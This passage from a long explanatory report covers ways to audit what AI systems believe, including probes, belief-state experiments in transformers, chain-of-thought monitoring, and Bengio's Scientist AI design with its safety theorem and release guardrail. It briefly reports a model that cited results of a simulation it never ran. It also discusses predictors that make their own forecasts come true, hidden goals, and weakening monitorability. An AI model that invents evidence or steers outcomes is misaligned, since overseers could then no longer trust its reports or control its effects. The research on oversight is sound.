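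Yang's two conditions don't exclude leakage. A soft score for "fur" has a plain meaning and affects the output, but it can still carry a hidden signal about cats. A stricter requirement would also limit what information can get through or around the checkpoint. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model*, tested one such limit in models of floods and river flow. Most of each prediction comes from declared rules and equations, and a learned correction can change the result by no more than a fixed amount. With the correction switched off, the model gives exactly the output of the declared rules and equations. The correction roughly halved the error when the declared rules were biased, but not otherwise. To find a faulty mechanism, Wang and colleagues repaired each candidate in turn and compared how far the error fell. This method ranked the faulty mechanism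 first every time.

### Changing the record and predicting the result

An auditor can run a similar experiment on a belief record:

1. Save the complete state of the system at the moment before a choice.
2. Change one weight or hypothesis in the record, and leave everything else alone.
3. Work out what the system should do if it acts on the changed record, and write this down.
4. Run the system from the changed state, several times if it makes random choices, and compare.

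The third step is easy for the tile agent because each plan's value equals the weight on its rule. The "switch" rule supports standing on the tile, and the "key" rule supports carrying the tile to the locked door. If the auditor keeps "no effect" at 0.21 and moves weight from "switch" to "key", the agent should change plans as soon as "key" has more weight than "switch". The table compares an agent that acts only on the record, one that averages the record with a hidden estimate of 0.62 for "switch" and 0.17 for "key", and one that ignores the record.

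| Weight on switch | Weight on key | Acts only on the record | Averages it with a hidden estimate | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.17 | Stand | Stand | Stand |
| 0.42 | 0.37 | Stand | Stand | Stand |
| 0.37 | 0.42 | Carry | Stand | Stand |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | Carry | Stand | Stand |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | Carry | Carry | Stand |

An auditor who tried only the last row would pass the second agent. Small changes on either side of the predicted turning point are more informative than one drastic change. For a world model as long as PoE-World's, the auditor would need a separate copy of the planner to compute the predictions.

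Rounding the weights is a useful extra check. If rounding 0.6207 to 0.62 changes the agent's plan when no two plans were nearly tied, some part of the agent responds to the digits that rounding removed.

Even a perfect result on these edits shows only that the record influences what the system does. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier, which has 500 unnamed values alongside its 22 named concepts, would do well, since correcting the named concepts reliably improved its answers. It also gave those concepts much the same importance as the leak-free model did. He concludes that such leakage can be harmless. But the classifier's extra 26 points of accuracy came from information outside the named concepts, and an auditor who edited only those concepts would learn nothing about that information.

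The auditor can look for such a path by doing the reverse, freezing the record and changing everything else. Suppose the tile agent's weights stay fixed while the screen repeatedly shows the door opening with nobody near the tile. An agent that acts only on its record should keep to its plan. If it walks over to wait by the door, it has learned about the timer somewhere the auditor can't see.

An agent that passes both tests can still walk into a trap that its record doesn't list. The results also apply only to the situations the auditor tried. A trained network that chooses the moves might follow the record in rooms with red tiles and ignore it on a bridge. If ordinary code chooses the moves instead, the auditor can read it and check that it uses the same calculation in every room.

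## Can the same beliefs be read out of an end-to-end network?

An end-to-end network that plays the tile game has no belief record to edit or freeze. It may still hold something like the weights 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21 in its *activations*, the numbers its units compute while processing an input. If auditors could read those weights reliably, a separate list of hypotheses would add little.

### Looking for an ideal observer

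To find beliefs inside a network, researchers need a task for which they know what the network ought to believe. A *hidden Markov process* provides one. It moves among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer has to infer the state from the symbols. Suppose a process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then either a 0 or a 1 at random. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random symbol, so the observer gives a probability of 2/3 that the random step comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If another 1 follows, it must be the random symbol, and the observer now knows the process's place in the cycle.

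These probabilities make up the observer's *belief state*, which can contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next symbol a 50 per cent chance of being 0, and so does one who has just seen a 0 followed by a 1. But the second observer also knows that the symbol after that will be a 0.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol of such processes. In one process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about a single hidden state. The points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. The researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sums of 64 activations from the network's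 final layer that came closest to the ideal observer's probabilities. When they plotted these sums, the fractal appeared, although the network had been given only symbols.

A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern by luck, so the researchers fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and checked that it worked on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a blob in the middle of the triangle. In another process, many belief states gave the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). To recover these belief states, however, they had to combine the activations of every layer.

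Later work examined how networks do this. Bayes's rule processes symbols one at a time, while a transformer processes them in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers carry out a partial version of Bayesian updating that fits their architecture.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of symbols. A full belief state over every combination would need 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately needs only 10, and the trained network used about 10. When the processes depended on one another, the network still treated them as independent at first, as a mean-field method does. This made its predictions worse, and it added the missing dimensions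 only gradually.

All these networks were tiny and learned from artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed, they gave each model 20,000 letters generated by the process, with no explanation. At the best layer, a linear map recovered the ideal observer's belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the activations at the last ten positions with activations representing a different belief. In the later layers, this made the model's predictions fit the new belief about as well as they normally fit the true one. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

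The high scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, and for three of the four families of process, sequences with almost no structure also produced surprisingly high scores. Fitting the map also required knowing what an ideal observer would believe, which they could calculate because they had built each process. Nobody can calculate this when a model's beliefs are about a hospital or a company's network.

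### Predictions that no Bayesian would make

A Bayesian can't expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction. After the door has opened once, the tile agent gives switch a weight of 0.62 and the door a 0.45 chance of opening on the next try. The weight on switch will rise to 0.82 if the door opens and fall to 0.45 if it stays shut. The expected weight is therefore 0.45 × 0.82 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.62, the same as the current weight. This is the *martingale property*. It implies that a model that generates further data from its own predictions and then reads that data should, on average, predict the same as before.

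In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models up to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it continue the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 tosses, more of them drifted outside it. Models also clearly violated Bayesian expectations when the data came from a bell curve or described patients' symptoms. The researchers concluded that these models do not learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way, and noted that a model's forecast for a clinical trial could therefore depend on the order in which it considers the patients.

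Two replies accept the violations but dispute how much they matter. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a model predicts than an exact Bayesian. After 256 binary symbols, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with the 1 bit carried by a fair coin toss. They mixed in 1 per cent even guessing to avoid infinite penalties. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple frequency counts, especially when there was little data.

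In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

These replies are reassuring if you only want good predictions, but an auditor has more reason to worry, because a belief that changes with the order of the evidence has no single value to read. The martingale property still gives auditors a test they can run without knowing the correct answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to written reasoning by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts which way the belief will move. If it does, the model is entrenching its opinion instead of responding to evidence.

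The models in these experiments mostly answered without reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models both with and without reasoning. They invented eight classes of protein and six laboratory tests, and stated every prior and likelihood in the prompt. Without reasoning, every model finally gave the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, recent open models got almost exactly the right posteriors, and the best one matched the ideal. A harder version had no exact solution, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the reference answer when it could write and run code.

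These models did best when the prompt listed the hypotheses and they wrote out the Bayes's rule calculation, much as an explicit-hypothesis system would. They were also consistent only within one conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, in almost every test more than half of the sets of answers broke the laws of probability. Within one chat, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for another model.

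### The right average and no list

Designers train some networks to imitate Bayesian prediction. The best known is TabPFN, a *prior-fitted network* that predicts one column of a table from the others. To train such a network, designers write a program that draws a random hypothesis from a prior and uses it to generate a small data set. They hide one value, have the network predict it from the rest, and repeat this for a vast number of data sets. The network can do well only by approximating the average prediction of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

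After seeing one opening, a prior-fitted network trained on simulated tile episodes would output a probability of 0.45 for the next. That is the correct Bayesian answer, but it contains no rules. Weights of 0.3 on the key rule and 0.7 on the switch rule would also give 0.45, but would justify more confidence in the plan of standing on the tile. An auditor who saw only the output couldn't tell these cases apart.

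TabPFN is still easier to check than most networks because its prior is a program that people wrote. An auditor can read that program and use it for a version of simulation-based calibration. *Position* (2025), which argues that such networks are the future of Bayesian prediction, reports a small violation of the martingale property. When the networks are given data they generated themselves, their uncertainty shrinks slightly over the first few steps and then holds steady.

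### Probes and sparse features

The linear maps in the belief-state experiments are *probes*, simple models that predict some fact from a network's activations. A probe estimates one quantity that the auditor has chosen, such as the probability that a tile is a switch. Researchers test the probe on data they didn't use to fit it and compare it with a probe given only the raw inputs, to make sure that the network, not the probe, did the inference.

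In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes on three open language models that played games with hidden information. In a form of poker, for example, the probe had to identify an opponent's card. The researchers also asked the models directly, and the probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests. The exception was the test involving a secret word in a party game, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

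Probe accuracy fell when the inference took several steps. The opponent was one of two types, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Probes on the larger models were right more than 75 per cent of the time when the types differed in one simple habit, but less than 65 per cent when the model had to track separate habits for two kinds of round. The models' beliefs also became less Bayesian over a repeated game. By round 10, the correlation between their updates and the correct ones had dropped to less than half its starting value.

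The probes revealed much less about why the models acted as they did. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent in the repeated games, the model's play shifted in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In poker, one model's play did so only about half the time. The models also made poor use of the information they held. In about 95 per cent of the repeated games, a player who acted on the belief read by the probe would have earned more than the model did. The interventions of Balcells and colleagues worked much better, perhaps because predicting the next letter produced by a hidden process requires little except the belief state, while a choice in a game also depends on payoffs and habits.

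An auditor who uses probes has to think of each question in advance. *Sparse features* can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, then name each entry after the inputs that activate it most. For example, an entry for "trap" that became active in a room with a red tile would be a valuable warning.

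A lack of response from that entry would be weaker evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an entry may fail to respond to some cases of its concept because a more specific entry has absorbed them. For example, an entry for animals might not respond to dogs if dogs have their own entry. The paper recommends counting how many real cases an entry catches, and changing the entry to see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. It also describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later showed that both were partly right. The field has no standard procedure for auditing such claims, so an auditor cannot look up an accepted error rate for a sparse feature.

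### Descriptions in words

Researchers have also trained language models to put activations into words. Ahmed (2026) lists several kinds in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. *Activation Oracles* answer questions about a network's activations, and *natural-language autoencoders* learn to explain activations without human examples. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, so one way to check a description is to measure how well a second network can recover the activations from it. But as with ABBEL's notes, the words could pass this check and still be a private code. *Weight Oracles* read a network's connection strengths instead. They have simulated small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy on new cases, using outside code for part of the calculation.

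Ahmed's own experiment shows that a fluent description can be wrong. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no special training for this, every connection strength in small image classifiers and asked what they did. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a famous set of small photographs, the model named the data set correctly. It also noticed that the outputs fell into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals. But when Ahmed rearranged the outputs, it found the groups in their new places but still named the individual classes in the old, now incorrect, order. It also mistook three networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks and described a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images as one for animal photographs.

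The model did the local arithmetic well and filled in the meaning from data sets it had memorized. Most of the results come from single runs on one model, and a describer trained for the job may do better. The rearranged outputs are still a useful test for any describer, because a description that stays the same when the facts change comes from the describer's assumptions.

The easiest readout to obtain is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. It can include possibilities nobody asked about, rough probabilities, and evidence, all in ordinary language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that some misbehaviour will escape notice and that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the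 UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

An auditor can validate written reasoning by editing it to see whether the answer changes, or by checking its claims against a log of what the system did. The log matters because reasoning can cite evidence that doesn't exist. When Filbry and colleagues gave the model no way to run code in the harder protein task, it correctly recognized that the problem needed a simulation. In some cases it then reported a plausible posterior along with results from a simulation it had never run.

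### Networks written to be read

Designers can write a readable network from the start instead of decoding a trained one. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write code to set every connection strength in small transformers, with no training allowed. After each attempt, the agent saw its score and revised the network. A separate AI auditor checked for rule-breaking and for changes that a person couldn't understand.

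On 13 tasks with known methods, such as multiplication and sorting, every network written by Claude Opus 5.5 was right on all 2,000 unseen examples. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger with their difference. From 12 and 8 it gets 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 4 and 0, so the answer is 4. The network repeats a block of three units 1,000 times to do this, and anyone who knows the method can follow it.

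Language was harder. The networks did respectably on three of four tasks, but at spotting paraphrases they did no better than always giving the most common answer. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive contains 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that counts praise as criticism when it follows a word such as "not".

To test readability, the researchers had an AI describe each network in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt networks were all perfect on the 13 tasks, but this is weak evidence because the same AI can solve those tasks with no description. The sizes of the networks are stronger evidence. Those rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with about 2,000 times for those rebuilt without one. On the language tasks, the answers of networks rebuilt from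 a description had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals' answers, compared with 0.51 without a description.

The researchers also used this method to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and reading the resulting model helped them identify a confound in the data. But these networks compute answers without weighing rival hypotheses, so reading them reveals a mechanism more than a belief. They also aren't end-to-end networks in the usual sense, because their designers fixed the meaning of the parts in advance.

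### Scoring the four questions

| Audit question | Explicit record | Readout from a network | Where the network evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which possibilities does it consider? | Better. The whole list is open, though it may be too short. | Probes test only what the auditor names. Sparse features and written reasoning can suggest more, but may leave things out. | Language models, with no accepted error rate |
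| How strongly does it hold each one? | Slightly better. The number is there to look up, but the inference may be poor. | Very good for artificial processes, mixed in games. Stated probabilities are often usable for strong models. | The best probe results come only from toy processes |
| On what evidence? | Better. The auditor can remove an observation and recalculate. | The auditor can do the same with evidence in the prompt, but not with what the network learned in training. | Language models on small, artificial tasks |
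| Do the beliefs drive what it does? | Better if ordinary code chooses the action from the record. Otherwise the auditor has to test it. | Interventions work well on artificial processes and weakly in games. | Toy processes and simple games only |

The gap between networks and systems with explicit hypotheses is smallest for the strength of beliefs, because an auditor can ask a capable model how confident it is and compare its answers with what happens. The gap is largest for the evidence behind beliefs. Suppose the tile agent learned from thousands of earlier games that red tiles are usually switches, and some of those games were faulty. An auditor could delete the faulty games from an explicit record, but the developer of a network would have to retrain it without them or estimate the result of doing so.

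If the hypotheses in the record are in unfamiliar terms, the auditor needs probes and descriptions to interpret the record too, and most of the advantage in the first row disappears.

Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models may no longer need outside machinery to update their beliefs correctly. They still recommend an explicit belief state for an AI that does scientific research, so that it stays consistent between conversations and people can inspect its intermediate results.

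## Could a neural network be trained to weigh stated hypotheses honestly?

The most developed plan for combining neural networks with explicit hypotheses is the Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded. They would train a neural network to weigh hypotheses on any question, without the ready-made lists and probabilities that Filbry and colleagues put in their prompts. The network would estimate the probability of any plain-language statement given everything in its data, and a second component would propose the hypotheses to weigh.

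LawZero claims that the network would be very unlikely to develop hidden goals and, separately, that people could read its reasoning. An auditor of beliefs needs the readable reasoning, but almost all of the mathematics concerns hidden goals.

### From stored theories to generated ones

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) set out the first version, which had two neural networks, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would generate theories of cause and effect in proportion to their posterior probabilities, with higher priors for shorter theories. The inference machine would answer questions by approximating the average prediction of all the theories. It would learn largely from imaginary data produced by the world model, much as TabPFN learns from simulated tables.

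They compared this division to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing it well takes a large network. An auditor could read the theories, like the rules of Go, but not the inference. They conceded that the intuitive answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable", like a physicist's quick guess about how water will flow. If no compact theory fitted the data, the generator could, as what they said was a last resort, propose a small machine-learning model as its theory. Their methods for sampling theories had so far worked only on narrow subjects with short theories.

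*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which has a Predictor and an Explainer. The Predictor estimates the probability of a statement in a given context, and the Explainer proposes other statements that might help. Theories of cause and effect still define the correct posterior in the mathematics, but no component keeps a list of them. The system would write a new belief record for each question, so an auditor would have no complete list of possibilities to inspect.

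### One question, step by step

Every plain-language statement that is either true or false names a variable in the system. One example is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a sample probability of 0.05. "Hello!" doesn't name a variable, because it can't be true or false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" does.

Suppose a player called Mara has written on a forum about the red tile in room 5 of the game. Someone asks how likely the door is to open the next time the agent steps on the tile.

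1. *Contextualize the data.* Before training, software rewrites each source as a statement that is certainly true. Mara's post, "the red tile in room 5 is a switch", becomes "Mara wrote on 3 May that the red tile in room 5 is a switch". The game's log supplies a factual observation, "the door opened when the agent stepped on the tile". Only direct measurements, the output of code and proven results count as facts.
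2. *Propose latent statements.* The Explainer suggests unobserved statements that could account for the evidence. It must include "the red tile in room 5 is a switch", because Mara claimed it. It might add "Mara was joking".
3. *Weigh them.* The log alone gives a switch a probability of 0.62. Suppose Mara had a 0.5 chance of writing her post if the tile is a switch and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. Bayes's rule gives 0.31 ÷ (0.31 + 0.038), or 0.89. A well-trained Predictor would output a number close to this without working through the rule.
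4. *Average.* The door has a 0.6 chance of opening if the tile is a switch, and a 0.21 chance if it is a key or has no effect. The answer is 0.89 × 0.6 + 0.11 × 0.21, or about 0.56. Without the post it would have been 0.45.
5. *Check before releasing.* Ordinary code asks the Predictor how probable a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how probable it is if the answer doesn't. If the difference is too large, the user gets no prediction.

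When there are many latent statements, the system can't add up every combination of their truth values, so it samples combinations and averages the results. LawZero illustrates the last step with a user who asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it will and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure will cause harm, so the system withholds the figure.

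Contextualization matters most when many people repeat the same mistake. If a thousand players copied Mara's post, a network trained to imitate text would become more likely to repeat it. The Predictor should learn instead that players copy one another. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make the same point in *The Scientist AI*, using the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat.

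### Training without a stake in the outcome

A predictor that can influence events can look accurate by making its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The designers therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the network gives an answer, a condition they call *consequence invariance*. This also rules out choosing between saved versions of the network by how well each predicted later events, because that could favor a version that had made events more predictable. The designers can use later events only in a new data set, for a new round of training.

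The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. It would learn to answer hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if it announced 0.56, but would not be rewarded for announcing a figure that comes true. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues define neutrality mathematically by relabelling the future. Suppose a marker moves at random along a line, and announcing that it will go right makes it more likely to do so. If swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, a neutral Predictor has to treat the two directions as mirror images. It then can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, but it could steer it towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves that goal unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't exclude such goals.

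### What the safety theorem bounds

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even after the check before release, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Going from 1 to 2 per cent raises them by about 0.7.)

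Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands according to their *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from the correct posterior. Two numbers then matter:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random connections that have had no training.
- *C* is the most by which training multiplies that share within any band.

At every point in training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

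The proof takes a few lines, because an average over the bands can't exceed the largest value in any of them. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues argue for this but don't prove it. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and to cause serious harm it would have to misjudge 100 critical turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C is small because training never rewards consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

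The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors may be far from independent, since a Predictor with one mistaken general belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could make all 10,000 errors at once. They accept that such a systematic mistake would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare in every band. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

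The theorem also measures harm by the correct posterior rather than by the truth, so a Predictor that overlooks a hazard is still working correctly if the data contain no sign of it. An auditor would have to assume separately that a perfect Predictor, behind its guardrail, is safe over a long series of answers. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes that don't form a pattern, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, accordingly calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

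### Must the reasoning pass through readable statements?

Fornasiere and colleagues make the strongest version of the legibility claim. They write that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure", a causal model made of plain-language statements. The system could return these statements with its answer as an explanation trace. In the tile example, the trace would show a 0.89 probability that the tile is a switch, and how much this affects the door.

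The 2026 paper doesn't require this. The Predictor can answer directly, in one pass through the network, which Bengio and colleagues compare to human intuition. They describe the Explainer as a device for computational efficiency. The theorem applies with or without it, so a system could meet every condition and never explain an answer. An overseer could insist on the Explainer for important questions, though this would take more computing.

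Even then, the trace shows what the network estimated but not how it reached that estimate. An auditor who doubts the 0.89 can ask how likely Mara was to write her post if the tile isn't a switch, and the Predictor will return another number. Each answer helps narrow down where a mistake could lie, but the last answer is always an estimate made inside a neural network.

Information can also bypass the stated hypotheses. When the Predictor estimates the chance that the door opens if the tile is a switch, it may still have access to the whole context. If the Explainer had proposed only "the door is made of wood", the Predictor could give the door a 0.56 chance of opening whether or not it is wooden, and the average would be 0.56. The explanation would contribute nothing, but the probabilities would be consistent. Bengio and colleagues argue that training penalizes an explanation that doesn't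 support its conclusion, but their argument relies on the probabilities being inconsistent. The 2025 plan would have the system look for short explanations that reduce its uncertainty, which should discourage empty ones.

An auditor can check whether the network's answer depends on a stated hypothesis by setting that hypothesis to false and asking again. If the answer depends on "the tile is a switch", it should fall from 0.56 to 0.21. Setting "the door is made of wood" to false would leave the answer unchanged.

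A model's direct answer should also match the average of its answers under each latent statement, weighted by the probability it gives each statement. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven existing language models are consistent in this way without special training. Each model read a set of records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and had to infer something the records didn't state, such as whether the source was careful. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the final probability, the probability of each latent statement, and the final probability if that statement were true.

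GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points of consistency on average. Others did much worse on the hardest questions, which combined several claims and described the evidence only in words. Gemini 3.8 Flash was off by 0.64 in log-odds and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 0.80. In the tile example, a direct answer of 0.70 instead of 0.56 would be off by about 0.6.

For every model, answers tended to be less accurate when there was a larger gap between the direct answer and the average over hidden possibilities, so an auditor could use the gap as a warning without knowing the truth. The average comes from a calculation the auditor can read, but it wasn't reliably more accurate. When Gemini's two answers differed widely, the average was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller mean error in such cases. None of these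 models is a Scientist AI, whose training would penalize such gaps. The results suggest that consistency is achievable, and that an overseer who insists on a readable calculation may sometimes get a worse answer.

### What keeps the words honest?

A trace is useful only if its statements mean what they appear to mean. Bengio and colleagues expect the data to ensure this because the same word, such as "switch", would appear in forum posts, translations, contradictions and descriptions of logged events. Suppose the Predictor treated "the tile is a switch" as meaning "players call the tile a switch". When players are wrong, only the literal meaning would help predict what the doors do. A network that used the other meaning would need a separate explanation for the doors, and training favours compact explanations.

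The argument is convincing for tiles, because doors leave a record. It is weaker for a statement such as "this chatbot intends to deceive its user", since no instrument records intentions. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of latent statements would drift. He suggested testing whether the system uses these statements as an ordinary language model would. The 2026 paper adds tests with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what someone said.

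### Bengio's answer on latent knowledge

In the vault problem, an AI might report what a person watching the camera would believe instead of what it has worked out about the diamond. Bengio's answer starts with contextualization, which treats "a guard would say the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is on the pedestal" as separate statements, and an overseer asks about the second. Few subjects have many verified facts to learn from, but the Explainer has to consider "X is true" whenever someone claims X. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate the truth of claims, even those nobody has verified.

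Bengio then argues that the system might withhold what it has worked out but wouldn't lie. An answer near 1 counts as true, one near 0 as false, and anything between as unknown. Since every factual example in training is certain, he expects a system with enough data and computing power to be right whenever it is confident, and at worst to answer "unknown" about things it could have deduced. For uncertain matters such as future harm, the overseer can ask whether the correct posterior lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95, which has a definite answer. Bengio says this doesn't fully solve the problem but is enough for safety, because a guardrail can block any action whose risk is unknown.

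An answer of "unknown" is less satisfactory for an audit, because it might mean that the evidence is balanced or it might hide a firm conclusion. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the network could contain beliefs it can't express in words, which would never reach the Explainer.

The promise about confident answers also applies only to typical questions after enough training, and the paper allows that the network may be overconfident on rare ones. The vault's owners most need to know about a theft by a method that only the AI has worked out, and that would be a rare case.

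### Objections on feasibility and timing

Bengio and colleagues discuss the worry that the correct posterior might favour a hostile hypothesis, as in the argument about the universal prior. They reply that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without acting as one. If the evidence supported such a hypothesis, the hypothesis would appear in explanations. The Predictor would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent intends, so the guardrail would block more. This works only if the hypothesis explicitly predicts the harm in advance.

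Another objection is that contested claims, such as moral ones, may be neither true nor false. The data would record only that someone said "torture is wrong". Everyone can accept that the statement was made, but Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the system would find moral truths.

Critics doubt that a system can learn what causes what without acting in the world. Two quantities can rise together because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and telling which may require an experiment. The Predictor can't learn from trial and error, but its data can include experiments that people ran. Separate code could also search databases or run simulations and pass the results to the Predictor. Critics reply that laboratories that let their models explore freely will stay ahead. They also point out that a harmless predictor could still give dangerous advice, for instance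 by answering a question about curing cancer with a plan that involves building an AI agent. The guardrail might catch such a plan, but only if the designers' definition of harm covers it.

The full design would also take time to build. It can't start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people, so LawZero would have to rewrite the training text and train a network from scratch. LawZero has so far only stated requirements for several parts of the design.

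| Part | What the 2026 paper specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualization | Two kinds of record, with doubtful sources treated as claims | The algorithm that sorts and rewrites the data |
| Training objective | The correct posterior must be its only minimum | A working objective that meets the formal neutrality condition |
| Explainer | It must consider whether a claim is true when explaining why someone made it | How to train it to find the other statements that matter |
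| Guardrail | A comparison of the risk with and without an answer | The definition of harm, and how to stop many small risks from adding up |

LawZero does not appear to have published a test of a trained Scientist AI by early December 2026. It has published an experiment in which existing language models detected that researchers had disturbed their activations, but this doesn't test the Scientist AI design. In a July press release, LawZero said its team had proposed experiments to check the paper's assumptions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

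Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data to get early evidence. An auditor could then test part of the legibility claim by editing the model's explanations to see whether its answers depend on them.

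## Do explicit-hypothesis systems perform as well as end-to-end networks?

Nobody can test a trained Scientist AI yet, but researchers have run other systems with readable hypotheses on the same tests as ordinary language models. The scores matter to overseers because developers are unlikely to give up much performance to see a system's beliefs more clearly. The most useful tests are in the ARC-AGI series, where a system does well only by working out rules it hasn't been given.

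### Puzzles and games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of picture puzzles. Each shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Case and Danger (2026) explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles share a rule, and that the rules use only ideas nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and the designers removed any puzzles that a computer could solve by brute force.

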